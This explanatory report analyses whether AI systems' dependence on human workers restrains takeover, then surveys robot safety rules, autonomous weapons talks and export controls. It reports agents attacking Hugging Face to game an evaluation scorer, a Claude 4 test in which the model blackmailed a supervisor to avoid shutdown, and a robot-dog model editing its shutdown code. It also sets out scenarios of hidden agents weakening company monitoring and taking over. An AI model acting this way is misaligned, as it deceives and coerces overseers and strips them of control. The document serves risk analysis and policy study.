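The agents had worked out within hours how to calculate any flag. But after reading a paper about ExploitGym, they expected an automated scorer to check their records and reject flags they had not obtained in the intended way. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the flags.

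Other behaviour fits poorly with a drive for individual survival. Some agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their chances and crash their runs, because the results would help the group. Many had little to lose, since recruiters looked for agents that had nearly used up their computing budget or expected the scorer to reject them anyway. A forum version of the investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, quotes one agent that called the activity malicious and stayed out of the attack.

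The findings have limits. The investigators relied on AI tools that were often unreliable for much of their analysis of about 1,300 very long records. They could not run the main model themselves, and OpenAI chose the dates they examined. The agents' written reasoning may omit some of what influenced their actions.

Cotra, one of the investigators, considers the attack a major warning. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she writes that it feels more than halfway from the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier to an AI takeover. She thinks frontier agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company within another six months. They could then bring newer models into the operation and weaken the company's monitoring.

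None of this shows that an AI system would try to build or take over the physical infrastructure it needs. The shutdown tests involved finishing a task, usually computer work, and gave no system a chance to replace the people who maintain its hardware. The Hugging Face agents were trying to get a better score. Their attack does suggest that a large, coordinated and harmful project can grow out of a very small goal, without any long-term ambition.

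A more relevant test would put an AI system in charge of designing a simulated power plant and offer it two designs that meet its assigned goal equally well, one of which costs more but needs no human staff. If the system kept choosing the more expensive design when its instructions gave no reason to, that would be evidence of a tendency to seek independence. Researchers would have to vary the costs and instructions, since the system might just assume that its owners want automation.

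### The argument that needing people is a restraint

Yudkowsky has warned that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts answers that both sides can lose a conflict. Its argument has five steps:

1. A system with long-term goals has to keep running to achieve them.
2. It runs on hardware that people power, repair and replace.
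3. If it killed everyone now, the hardware would fail and the system would not achieve its goals.
4. To avoid this, it would first have to make sure that machines could do all the necessary work, which means trying it out.
5. People would notice the trials and could stop them.

AI Impacts imagines people asking an AI to prove that it can rebuild itself, for instance by designing self-copying spacecraft, and calls the request obviously dangerous. But the fifth step depends on people finding the trials alarming, and they might not if companies were already training AI systems to run chip factories.

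The third step depends on how the system expects people to treat it. Let q be the chance that it achieves its goal if people live, and p the chance if it kills them. If nothing else matters to the system, killing everyone helps only when

p > q

A system that expects a 90% chance of success alongside people would seek independence only if it were more than 90% sure of managing alone. One that expects its owners to replace it next month might put its chance of success alongside people at 2%, and then even a 5% chance of managing alone would be enough. So the restraint is weakest for a system that expects people to shut it down soon, unless it expects its replacement to pursue the same goals. People therefore can't count on this restraint when they are about to shut a system down, though that isn't a reason to avoid doing so.

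The system would also not need a complete supply chain at first. It could rely on existing chips for several years and gamble on learning to make new ones. Power and cooling would be more urgent, since they would probably fail long before the chips. Robots that could maintain a solar-powered data centre might therefore weaken the restraint of needing people long before robots could run a chip factory.

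### Where the restraint could fail

Needing people gives an AI system a reason to keep them alive, but no reason to leave them in charge. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* points out that an AI could rule the world without robots by enslaving people, and would need independent machines only if it wanted to rule without people. In the post's scenario, an AI first takes over one country through people it controls and then has robots built there, which gives other countries time to notice and attack.

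Cotra's route through an AI company needs even less. If the hidden agents gradually came to run the company while governments and armies grew dependent on its systems, people could keep running the power stations throughout, because they wouldn't know anything had changed.

An AI system could also try to coerce the people it needs. AI Impacts thinks it would be much harder to force or persuade everyone with the necessary skills than a small, carefully chosen group. That is true while the work takes millions of people. But Thorstad describes a test in which a model threatened one person. Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

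A system whose goals end soon would have less reason to care about what happens to its hardware. AI Impacts replies that such a system would also have less reason to kill people or gather resources. That makes a deliberate plan for extinction less likely, but the Hugging Face agents had a short task and still did serious damage to get information. A shortage of chips five years later would not restrain an agent that used a dangerous weapon to finish a similarly short task. AI Impacts accepts that an AI could destroy itself along with everyone else, as some murderers kill themselves along with their victims.

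Finally, a system could wrongly conclude that it no longer needed people. The restraint depends on what the system expects to happen, so a system that made this mistake could kill everyone even if it then broke down within weeks. The agents at OpenAI spent days on elaborate research to fool a check that did not exist. AI systems have also made basic mistakes about physical work. Luna, for example, failed to keep its shop staffed.

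AI Impacts is right that a careful system would want to test its abilities first, but not every system would be careful. If 100 different systems each had a 1% chance of badly overestimating their ability to manage alone, and their mistakes were independent, there would be a 63% chance that at least one made this error. That system would still need a motive and the means to act on it. Systems can also wrongly think that they need people, which would make the restraint last longer.

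### RAND's study of extinction

A team at RAND asked whether AI could kill every human being if it tried. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). The team started from the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it with scenarios involving nuclear weapons, disease and climate change.

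Nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to kill everyone. The world's 12,000 or so warheads could not reach everyone directly, irradiate all usable farmland, or produce as much ash as the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. A combination of diseases could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but an AI would still have to find the communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, but a few hundred million tonnes of much stronger greenhouse gases would make the whole planet uninhabitable, if an AI could get them produced without being stopped.

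The RAND team concluded that an AI would need all four of the following:

- an objective that involves extinction
- control of the key physical systems, such as chemical plants or the means to launch missiles
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to carry on without people to support it

The last requirement exists because the AI would have to keep acting after society began to collapse, for instance to reach the survivors. This is a lower bar than Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency, because the system would only have to last until the last survivors were dead, which might take months or years, and would not have to make any new chips. A few well-protected sites with their own power, spare parts and some capable robots might be enough. The system would need far more to keep running afterwards.

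Critics of the study say there was no good reason to assume that a future AI would limit itself to three known methods. They also argue that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in 8,000 of the country's inhabitants. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could take as long as it liked to do anything else, including causing human extinction.

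The objection about methods is fair, though it doesn't show how likely an unknown method is. The objection about conquest doesn't refute RAND's findings, because the study was about extinction, not about who governs. But it does change what the fourth requirement means for safety. After a takeover, an AI could openly order people to build the robots and factories that would replace them. The AI's dependence on people would then delay extinction but give no one a way to prevent it, unless the workers could still refuse.

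### How the protection changes as fewer workers are needed

Workers can refuse effectively only if the system can't find enough others. Suppose that m people have a necessary skill and the system needs n of them. To leave it short of workers, at least

m − n + 1

people have to refuse. The table uses a skill that 100,000 people have.

| Workers the system needs | Refusals needed to stop it | Share of skilled workers |
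|---|---|---|
| 90,000 | 10,001 | 10% |
| 50,000 | 50,001 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 99,001 | 99% |
| 200 | 99,801 | 99.8% |

An ordinary strike can stop a system that needs most of the skilled workers. If the system needs only 200, almost every skilled worker has to refuse, and the system can concentrate its bribes and threats on the few who are most likely to give in. Training new workers would increase m and make it even harder for a refusal to succeed.

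Refusing to work is more effective when few people have the necessary skills. If only 250 people could do a job that takes 200, 51 refusals would be enough to stop the work. A few hundred specialists in a chip factory could therefore protect people better than a million drivers could. But the specialists would have to know what they were refusing and be able to refuse safely. They might also hesitate if people had come to rely on the same AI system for food, medicine and electricity.

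As of late 2026, AI systems' dependence on people is good protection against a patient, well-informed system killing everyone to pursue long-term goals. Such a system would destroy its own power supply, because it has no robots that could replace the crews who keep the power running. Dependence protects much less against takeover, because a system could gain a great deal of power while people kept maintaining it. If a system doesn't care about its future, or misjudges what it can do alone, dependence does little except make a long campaign harder to finish.

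These protections would disappear at different times. A system that still needed a few hundred people would have a reason to keep them and whoever fed and supplied them alive, but not the rest of the world's eight billion people. By then, strikes would probably have stopped working too. People would therefore lose most of their leverage well before the AI system became self-sufficient.

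## Safety and security rules for robots

Most rules for robots today are meant to prevent injuries, such as a robot arm striking a worker. Some newer rules also cover hacking and machines that learn. A company that openly hands its maintenance to robots has to follow these rules, so they could affect how much control people keep over the robots.

### The European Union's Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces an older directive. It covers most powered equipment with moving parts, from circular saws to humanoids. It excludes machines designed for the military or the police, and research machines for temporary use in laboratories. An AI company could therefore try out a purpose-built experimental robot in its own laboratory without meeting the regulation's requirements.

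Most of the duties fall on the manufacturer, who has to assess the risks, design the machine to reduce them, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark that allows sale across the EU. A company that builds machines for its own use counts as a manufacturer too. If a factory's robots built more robots for the same factory, a person or a company would still have to take legal responsibility for the new ones.

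Under the European Union's machinery regulation, manufacturers of most machines check their own products. An outside body must assess systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function, such as stopping a robot's arm when someone comes close. The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", which might cover any trained neural network or only systems that keep learning after delivery. On the narrower reading, a neural network that no longer changes could control the safety stop without outside assessment.

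The planner that decides what a humanoid robot does next may not need outside assessment under either reading, because its purpose is to get work done. If conventional software keeps the robot from hurting people, the manufacturer can assess the whole robot without an outside assessor, however capable the planner is.

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can require outside assessment for a whole category of machinery without a new law. The category must present a serious inherent risk and meet one further condition, such as a lack of suitable standards or uncertainty about how to assess a new technology. Both of these examples arguably apply to walking humanoids. The Commission would still have to establish the serious risk, partly from accident records, and there are probably few of those for humanoids so far.

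### Limits on learning and supervision

The European Union has special requirements for machines with self-evolving behaviour that work with some autonomy. Their control systems must not make them act beyond their "defined task and movement space", and people must always be able to correct the machines to keep them safe. Neither the machines nor their operators may change the machines' settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machines are learning.

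The task limit is only as strict as the manufacturer's definition of the task. A robot has little freedom if its task is to move boxes between certain shelves, but it could do almost anything a technician does if its task is general maintenance. The requirements also apply only where a machine presents the corresponding hazard, defined as a possible source of injury or damage to health. A robot that safely repaired a cooling pump against its owner's wishes might therefore not break this rule.

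Mobile machines that handle their own safety without an operator's constant involvement need, "where relevant", a supervisory function that lets a person follow the machine remotely and receive alerts. The supervisor can use it to give only three commands: start, stop, or move to a safe position. The machine must be unable to operate when the function is off.

The supervisor does not have to watch constantly, and the regulation sets no limit on how many machines one person can supervise. If a warehouse has 500 robots and each needs five minutes of attention a day, the total is about 42 hours of work, which two people on duty around the clock could manage. If all 500 raised an alert at once, those two people would need nearly 21 hours to deal with them. Supervision that works well for scattered faults could therefore fail during an attack on the whole fleet.

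### Stopping a machine

Under the European Union's rules, a machine must have a control that brings it safely to a complete stop, and this control must take priority over the controls that start it. Most machines also need an emergency stop that works in every operating mode and doesn't restart the machine when released. Where several machines work together, their stop controls must also be able to stop any related equipment that would be dangerous to leave running.

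Separate rules cover how mobile machines travel. For example, a remote-controlled machine must stop automatically if it receives no valid signal within a set time. Autonomous mobile machines must work inside a protected zone, detect people and obstacles, or do both, depending on the risk.

The regulation requires a machine to cut the energy to its motors after a normal stop, but a humanoid may fall on someone if its legs lose power. The regulation also allows a stop that leaves the power on when operation requires it, as long as the stopped state is monitored and maintained. That could keep a humanoid upright, but it leaves software in control of a robot that people are trying to stop.

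### Protection against tampering

Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption. Control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could create a hazard. The European Union also requires machines to show which safety software they are running and to record any change to it, legitimate or not. These records must remain available for five years. For autonomous machines, data on the safety software's decisions must remain available for one year.

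These records would help investigators reconstruct an attack, but the regulation does not require any particular defence, such as digital signatures on updates. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties apply from December 2027, separately requires secure ways of distributing updates for most connected products.

The reference to third parties also leaves a gap, because an AI system that the owner has put in charge of the robots is hardly a third party. The ban on hazardous changes by the machine itself would cover part of this case, but only if the change could injure someone.

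### How the regulation fits with the AI Act

The requirements for "high-risk" systems in the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, would have applied directly to machinery, alongside the Machinery Regulation. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a part of the Act where only a few provisions apply. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that, in principle, manufacturers will not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

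The additions have to reflect the AI Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, and its rules on monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. The European Union left out the Act's duties for organisations that use high-risk AI, such as assigning competent people to oversee it. A manufacturer may therefore have to design a robot for human oversight, but the AI Act does not require the warehouse that buys the robot to assign someone to oversee it. Workplace safety law might still require that.

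The omnibus also clarified which AI counts as a safety component. AI that only automates work or makes it more efficient has no safety function, but it can still count as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property. A humanoid's planner will often meet this condition, unless separate software reliably prevents accidents.

The AI Act still applies directly to some AI in critical infrastructure, including safety components used to run the electricity supply or critical digital infrastructure. These rules apply from 2 December 2027. They could cover some of the AI that looks after power plants and data centres, so they could matter more for self-maintaining AI than the rules on ordinary machinery do.

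### Missing standards for walking robots

Laws like the Machinery Regulation set general goals and leave the engineering details to technical standards. If a manufacturer follows an officially recognised standard, its machine is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

The most relevant standards for walking robots were not ready in late 2026. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a guide in Robot Magazine, reports that ISO had published none of the five texts the guide reviewed. ISO 25785-1, which covers industrial mobile robots that must balance actively, is the closest match for a humanoid in a factory, but it had no publication date. A new edition of ISO 13482, on service robots, was awaiting final approval in September. The same humanoid could come under different standards on a production line and in a service job.

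Manufacturers can still sell humanoids in the EU without these standards, but they have to show directly that each design meets the regulation's general requirements. Companies could then interpret "adequate" protection against tampering differently.

Security standards may also have less research to draw on than standards for physical safety. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published since 2021 and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with cybersecurity.

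### China's proposal

China plans to write mandatory standards specifically for humanoid robots. On 2 December 2026, its industry ministry announced a public consultation on a standard for their ethical design, according to Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026). The ministry also sought comments on eight other mandatory standards, including separate ones for humanoids' electrical and mechanical safety. The consultation ran from 3 to 9 December. It concerned plans to draft the standards, so none was in force and the details could change.

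The ethics standard would require every humanoid to have a unique code that no one can alter. Xinhua does not specify the technology. A number engraved on the frame would fit its description, and a secret key inside a protected chip might too, but only the chip could prove the robot's identity over a network.

Most of the other requirements Xinhua lists concern robots in homes and care. Humanoids would have to remind people that they are robots, encrypt biometric data and ask before intimate physical contact. They would also need a single control that switches off their emotional mode. The plan also covers algorithms and tracing responsibility, which could be more relevant to industrial robots.

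### The American approach

The United States appears to have no federal law that sets general safety requirements for robots. Employers must protect workers from recognised serious hazards. General workplace rules on machine guards and cutting power before repairs also apply to robots. The main technical standard for industrial robots is voluntary. Some sectors have stricter rules. For example, the Federal Aviation Administration requires most drones to broadcast their identity and location.

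Agility Robotics, which owns the RoboFab humanoid factory, wants the emphasis on voluntary standards to continue. Its chief executive, Peggy Johnson, asked American policymakers to prefer industry-led safety frameworks to binding regulation, according to Le Fil Robotique, which notes that the company has a commercial interest in the outcome. Voluntary standards can adapt faster than laws, but a manufacturer that wants to save money on security can ignore them.

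### RAND's framework

RAND's paper on hijacked robots proposes rules for a danger more extreme than workplace accidents. Vermeer and colleagues arrange their measures as a pyramid, with safe design at the bottom, security in the middle and law at the top. They also want designers to prefer specialised robots to general-purpose ones.

Robots should be designed to handle their own failures safely. A robot that can't continue should go somewhere it can wait safely, such as a corner of the room or the side of the road. A malfunctioning drone should prioritize avoiding people, then avoiding critical infrastructure. People should monitor the crucial points of any hazardous operation.

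Specialisation limits what an attacker can do with a hacked robot. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, can do much less harm than a humanoid. Vermeer and colleagues want each robot to have only the hardware and software its job requires, and they want regulators to ask for a justification of anything extra.

Specialised robots are less economical at small sites than at large ones. A small workshop might need eight hours of lifting a day, four of cleaning and two of inspection. One general robot could do all of this in 14 hours, while three specialised robots would stand idle most of the time. A large warehouse can buy each type in proportion to the work and keep them all busy.

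Specialised robots are a weaker safeguard against an AI system that controls many of them, because a fleet of lifters, welders and inspection robots could together do most of what a group of humanoids can do. Odd repair jobs would still be harder, because the fleet might have no suitable machine.

Vermeer and colleagues suggest that robots should accept wireless commands only from authorised sources over an encrypted channel. Robots would receive software updates only by wire, while at rest at an authorised charging station. They could also announce their location and status to people and machines nearby. Vermeer and colleagues offer these rules as examples that would need careful study before anyone adopted them.

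The law would add liability for manufacturers, mandatory standards and some bans. Vermeer and colleagues would usually allow specialised cleaning robots in homes and offices but keep them out of military command centres and the Oval Office. They suggest a possible ban on fully autonomous systems that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials. Robots that combine mobility, skilful hands and enough onboard computing for a very capable AI might need to be banned from sensitive places and carefully regulated elsewhere.

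Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that there are "few—if any" comprehensive restrictions that would not harm economic competitiveness. The abilities that make a hijacked robot dangerous also make ordinary robots useful. For example, a robot that replaces pumps in a data centre needs to move around and use its hands well, so a ban on the riskiest combination of abilities would also stop many legitimate repair robots.

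Enforcement would be difficult too. Companies could obey the wording of a ban but defeat its purpose, for instance by selling a humanoid without a powerful computer and leaving owners to plug one in. Vermeer and colleagues also doubt that inspections could keep up with a very large number of robots. They recommend building the institutions early, while designs are still cheap to change.

### A hostile update in a warehouse

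Suppose a warehouse has 500 wheeled robots, each with two arms. One night the update server sends them new software that makes them block the exits and ram the shelves. An outsider might have broken into the server, or the AI system that manages the fleet might have written the software and sent it through the proper channel.

An emergency stop can work in either case if it cuts the power through a circuit the new software can't change. If the button only sends a signal to the new software, the software can ignore it. The model controlling Palisade Research's robot dog avoided shutdown in a similar way, by editing the shutdown code.

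Staff also need time to reach the buttons. If ten workers each need 30 seconds per robot, they will take 25 minutes to stop all 500. A switch that signals a separate receiver in every robot could stop them in seconds, but anyone who gained control of the transmitter could shut down the warehouse.

Signed updates protect robots against most outside attackers. The manufacturer uses a secret key to compute a signature from the software file, and each robot checks the signature with a matching public key. If anyone changes even one character of the file, the check fails and the robot rejects the update. An outsider who controls the update server but doesn't have the secret key therefore can't get robots to accept altered software. Signing does not protect them if the attacker has stolen the key, or if the AI system has permission to sign updates.

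Requiring both the manufacturer and the warehouse to sign each update would make it harder for an attacker to install one using stolen keys. If an attacker has a 1% chance of stealing each key in a given year, and the two thefts are independent, the chance of stealing both that year is 0.01%. But if the same AI system prepared updates for the manufacturer and approved them for the warehouse, the second signature would add almost no protection. A person would have to hold one of the keys and understand what the update did.

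RAND's suggestion of wired updates would slow the attack. If each robot visited a charging station once every eight hours and the visits were evenly spread, about 63 of the 500 robots would get the hostile software in the first hour. Staff might notice their behaviour and stop the update before it reached the rest. An attacker could avoid this by making the software stay inactive until every robot had it.

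An identity code would help the owner find the affected robots and help investigators trace their history. It would not prevent any of the damage, because a hijacked robot keeps its code, and the code does not identify who is giving the robot orders. A report of the software each robot is running, like the one the EU requires, would be more useful during the attack. A separate protected chip would have to produce the report, since hostile software could misreport its own version.

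A limit on onboard computing works differently. The number of weights that fit in a robot's memory is at most

W = M / b

where M is the memory in bytes and b is the number of bytes per weight. A robot with 16 gigabytes has room for 8 billion weights at two bytes each. Developers can compress many models to about half a byte per weight, and then 32 billion fit. The smaller Qwen model that copied itself between computers in Air and colleagues' experiment has 27 billion weights, so a compressed version could just about fit, though it would probably run slowly. A legal limit on memory would therefore need regular revision as compression and small models improved.

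If the robots had too little onboard computing power to run a capable planner, they would depend on a remote server, and staff could cut them off from it by switching off the wireless network. The robots could still follow simple orders already in their memory, such as driving into the shelves, but they would find it much harder to adapt when people fought back or to carry out repairs for weeks on their own. Limiting onboard computing is therefore a poor defence against brief sabotage, but it could hinder robots trying to maintain themselves.

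It also makes robots more dependent on wireless connections, which RAND wants to restrict. An authorised connection gives no protection if the AI system on the authorised server is the attacker.

### Accidents, outsiders and disobedient AI systems

The table compares how the safeguards would work against a programming mistake, an outside attacker and an AI system that already has permission to manage the robots.

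| Safeguard | Programming mistake | Outside attacker | AI system with permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop on a separate circuit | Stops the robots | Stops the robots | Stops the robots if people are there to use it |
| Signed updates | Little help, since the faulty update has a valid signature | Blocks attackers who lack the keys | Little help unless a person must also approve |
| Identity code | Shows which robots to repair | Helps investigators afterwards | Little help |
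| Limit on onboard computing | Little help | Limits the robots once staff cut the network | The same, if people control the network |
| Speed and movement limits that updates can't change | Reduce injuries | Reduce injuries | Reduce injuries, but the AI system stays in charge |

Some rules meant for accidents also help against attacks, because a robot that physically can't move fast will do less harm no matter who controls it. Protections against tampering mainly target outsiders. The hardest case is an AI system that misuses permissions it already has, because its commands and updates look legitimate.

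Two of the example policies from Vermeer and colleagues address that case. The first would bar artificial general intelligence from running inside robot controllers, and the second would bar it from creating or downloading controllers without a person's direct authorisation and supervision. A large model could still help produce a narrower program for the robot. Both rules depend on a definition of artificial general intelligence, and experts don't agree on one. Requiring a person to approve any controller written by an AI system would avoid this problem, but the rule would cover far more software, and reviewers might start approving it without reading it.

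The Machinery Regulation has no rule of this kind. An AI system can legally decide what a fleet of robots does all day, as long as the machines are safe and a person can stop them where the law requires it. Robots could do every repair in a power station and still comply. The European Union even requires manufacturers to limit the need for operators to intervene, including for maintenance and repair. This rule protects people from dangerous machinery, but it also encourages manufacturers to build machines that need less human help.

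## Limits on autonomous weapons and on trade in robots

Product safety law lets an AI system direct robots continuously as long as they don't endanger anyone. The longest-running attempt to limit machine autonomy by international agreement concerns weapons. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers.

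### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The member states gave the work to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage (attack) a target without human intervention.

The definition does not mention AI or the weapon's shape. It excludes a drone if a remote operator has to choose the target and fire. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who switches on an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

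The word "can" broadens the definition. A drone with a manual mode and an autonomous mode seems to fall under it even while a pilot is steering. So does a weapon that gives its operator ten seconds to veto an attack, because the attack goes ahead if the operator does nothing.

### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

Most treaty proposals would ban the worst autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants to ban those that have unpredictable effects or target people directly. It would let other autonomous weapons attack only "military objectives by nature" (ICRC, 2026), such as tanks and warships, which are military whatever they are doing. A school can become a military objective, for example if soldiers use it as a base, but that would be much harder to determine from a machine's sensor data.

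Under these rules, a drone that searched a town for enemy soldiers would be illegal. A ship's gun that automatically shot down incoming missiles could be legal if its crew could predict and limit what it would do.

The expert group agreed on a text on 4 September 2026. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented it the following week, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The text defines the weapons, confirms that the laws of war apply to them, requires human judgement and control, and covers ways to reduce risks and keep people accountable. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had demanded major changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. When the group's final session began, the ICRC was still asking states to add the ban on targeting people.

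### What human control means

Under these texts, a weapon can be under human control without a person approving each strike. In den Bosch said the agreed measures are based on a requirement that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots also says that users' understanding of how a system functions is a key part of "meaningful human control" (*Statement on Box V*, 2026).

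A commander can exercise some control before launch by limiting where a weapon searches and for how long. Suppose a drone looks for tanks, and let d be the number of civilian vehicles per square kilometre, A the area it searches, and f the chance that it mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank. The expected number of mistakes is

E = d × A × f

With 20 civilian vehicles per square kilometre and an error rate of one in 1,000, a search of one square kilometre produces 0.02 mistakes on average, and a search of 100 square kilometres produces two. Limiting the search area can therefore reduce the danger without changing the weapon or its software, and without anyone watching the drone. But the limit works only if the commander knows the density of civilian vehicles and the error rate reasonably well, and the error rate may be much higher in fog or in a city where the developers never tested the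 weapon.

This kind of control suits a mission with a clear end. It would work poorly for robots that maintain a power station for years, because nobody could foresee most of what they would have to do.

### The case for a treaty and the case against it

Supporters of a treaty argue that armed forces can't reliably obey the laws of war with weapons they can't predict. Those laws require armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. The UN human rights office doubts that machines can make such complex judgements, and worries about who would be accountable for them. It also warns that unless states ban weapons that target people, armed groups and criminals could obtain them. Austria argues that without common rules each country will interpret the law in its own way, and that the technology is developing too fast for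 more years of discussion.

Russia's delegate said in September that existing law already covers weapons with AI. He saw no convincing argument for new preventive restrictions and said the weapons could have big advantages in reducing harm. Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide how to exercise it. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters reporting, lists Russia, the United States and Israel among the opponents of the plan for binding rules. The United States has long preferred voluntary commitments.

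Russia is right that existing law already applies to autonomous weapons. But if every state chooses its own form of control, "human control" could mean anything from a person studying each target to a person only switching the weapon on. Autonomous weapons might hit fewer civilians than frightened soldiers do, but outsiders can't easily check, because public information often doesn't show how much people were involved in a particular attack.

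Other large military powers were less definite in September. China said it supported the "continuous development of rules" and wanted a mandate acceptable to everyone. Britain praised the expert group's text and asked for a new mandate based on it, but did not call for a treaty. Ukraine, which is using large numbers of drones in its war, was among the countries that supported or would accept a new protocol, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua.

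Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, 66 of them members of the convention. Around 100 wanted binding rules fairly soon. This support was not enough, because the convention decides by consensus, so one objection can block a decision.

### The November 2026 conference

The convention's members met for their Seventh Review Conference on 16 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. The Greek site InfoCom reports that some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and that delegates argued over a few words until after 4 a.m. on 21 November.

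The members agreed to spend two more years on autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group will now develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The earlier mandate, quoted in United Nations (2025), was only to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Drafting the instrument is a step forward, but the members have again postponed resolving their main disagreement.

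Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though the UN secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC said states had missed an opportunity. It pointed to an October resolution in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, in which it said 163 states had called for negotiations on an instrument. The full Assembly votes separately on the committee's resolutions, and neither vote obliges states to negotiate.

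Many more states supported talks in the committee than the hundred or so that wanted binding rules in Geneva. Some governments may have backed talks on "an instrument" because it could still turn out to be voluntary.

States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as they did for landmines in the 1990s and cluster munitions in the 2000s. InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officials want them to prepare for this. Russia says another forum would be counterproductive. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine or cluster munition treaties, so a treaty made this way would probably not bind the countries whose autonomous weapons matter most. It could still discourage other countries from buying such weapons.

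### Why autonomy is hard to verify

Inspectors can count missiles and measure their range, but they can't tell by looking at a drone whether it needs a person's approval to attack, because the same airframe, camera and explosive can work with or without it. Changing the software could take minutes and would leave no visible trace.

Inspecting a drone's software would help only a little. An inspector could check that the program's digital fingerprint matches that of an approved version, but the owner could install another program after the inspector left. Armed forces would also be reluctant to show their code, since an enemy could use it to find weaknesses.

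Watching a weapon in use may also fail to show whether it selected its own target. If a drone still hits its target after jamming has cut its radio link, it must have guided itself for the last part of the flight. But a person may have chosen the target before the link failed.

Records of staff and attacks might be more revealing. If n operators work for h hours and their unit makes a attacks, the average time an operator can spend on each one is at most

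t = n × h / a

If 20 operators oversee 600 attacks in an hour, they have an average of two minutes for each attack. If a proper check of a target takes five minutes, they can make at most 240 proper checks in that hour, so at least 360 attacks go ahead without one. This method can show that there was too little human control, but it can't prove that there was enough, because an operator may approve a target without looking at it. It also depends on the army keeping honest records during a war.

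Inspectors could also check decisions made when armed forces buy military AI. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI held an event on these purchases in March 2026. According to the event's description, published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, buyers specify at this stage how people will work with a system, and lawyers review it. Contracts and legal reviews could therefore show what a government intended, though not what its software does after later updates.

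### What this implies for civilian robots

An agreement to keep civilian robots under human control would face the same problem with software. A weapons treaty can at least require a human to decide on each attack, but a repair robot makes thousands of small decisions a day, and requiring approval for all of them would defeat the purpose of using a robot. Negotiators would have to pick out a few important decisions, such as starting up a new robot factory.

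Civilian robots would in some ways be easier to check than military ones, because warehouses have less to keep secret than armies do, and labour inspectors, insurers and customers already have some access to them. Governments could also require companies to log who approved what, and compare the logs with payrolls as in the calculation above.

Another option is to limit things that inspectors can count, such as robots, factories or precision gears. Such a limit would be easier to verify but less targeted, because a thousand remote-controlled robots would count the same as a thousand that need no human help. Companies would lose useful machines of both kinds.

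### China's export licences

Governments already check some robots at the border. On 30 November 2026, China's commerce ministry and customs administration published Announcement No. 63, which IT Home reprinted in full. From 29 December, exporters need a licence for legged robots that have any one of the properties listed in the announcement, and for related joints, software and technology.

| Property | Robots with feet | Robots with wheels on their legs |
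|---|---|---|
| Weight at rated load | At least 80 kg with the battery or 65 kg without | The same |
| Stable operation | At 55°C or above, or −30°C or below | The same |
| Communication | Radio set or satellite | The same |
| Top speed | At least 20 km/h | At least 25 km/h |
| Range | At least 15 km | At least 25 km |
| Length of jump | At least 60 cm | At least 100 cm |
| Height of climb | At least 30 cm | At least 80 cm |

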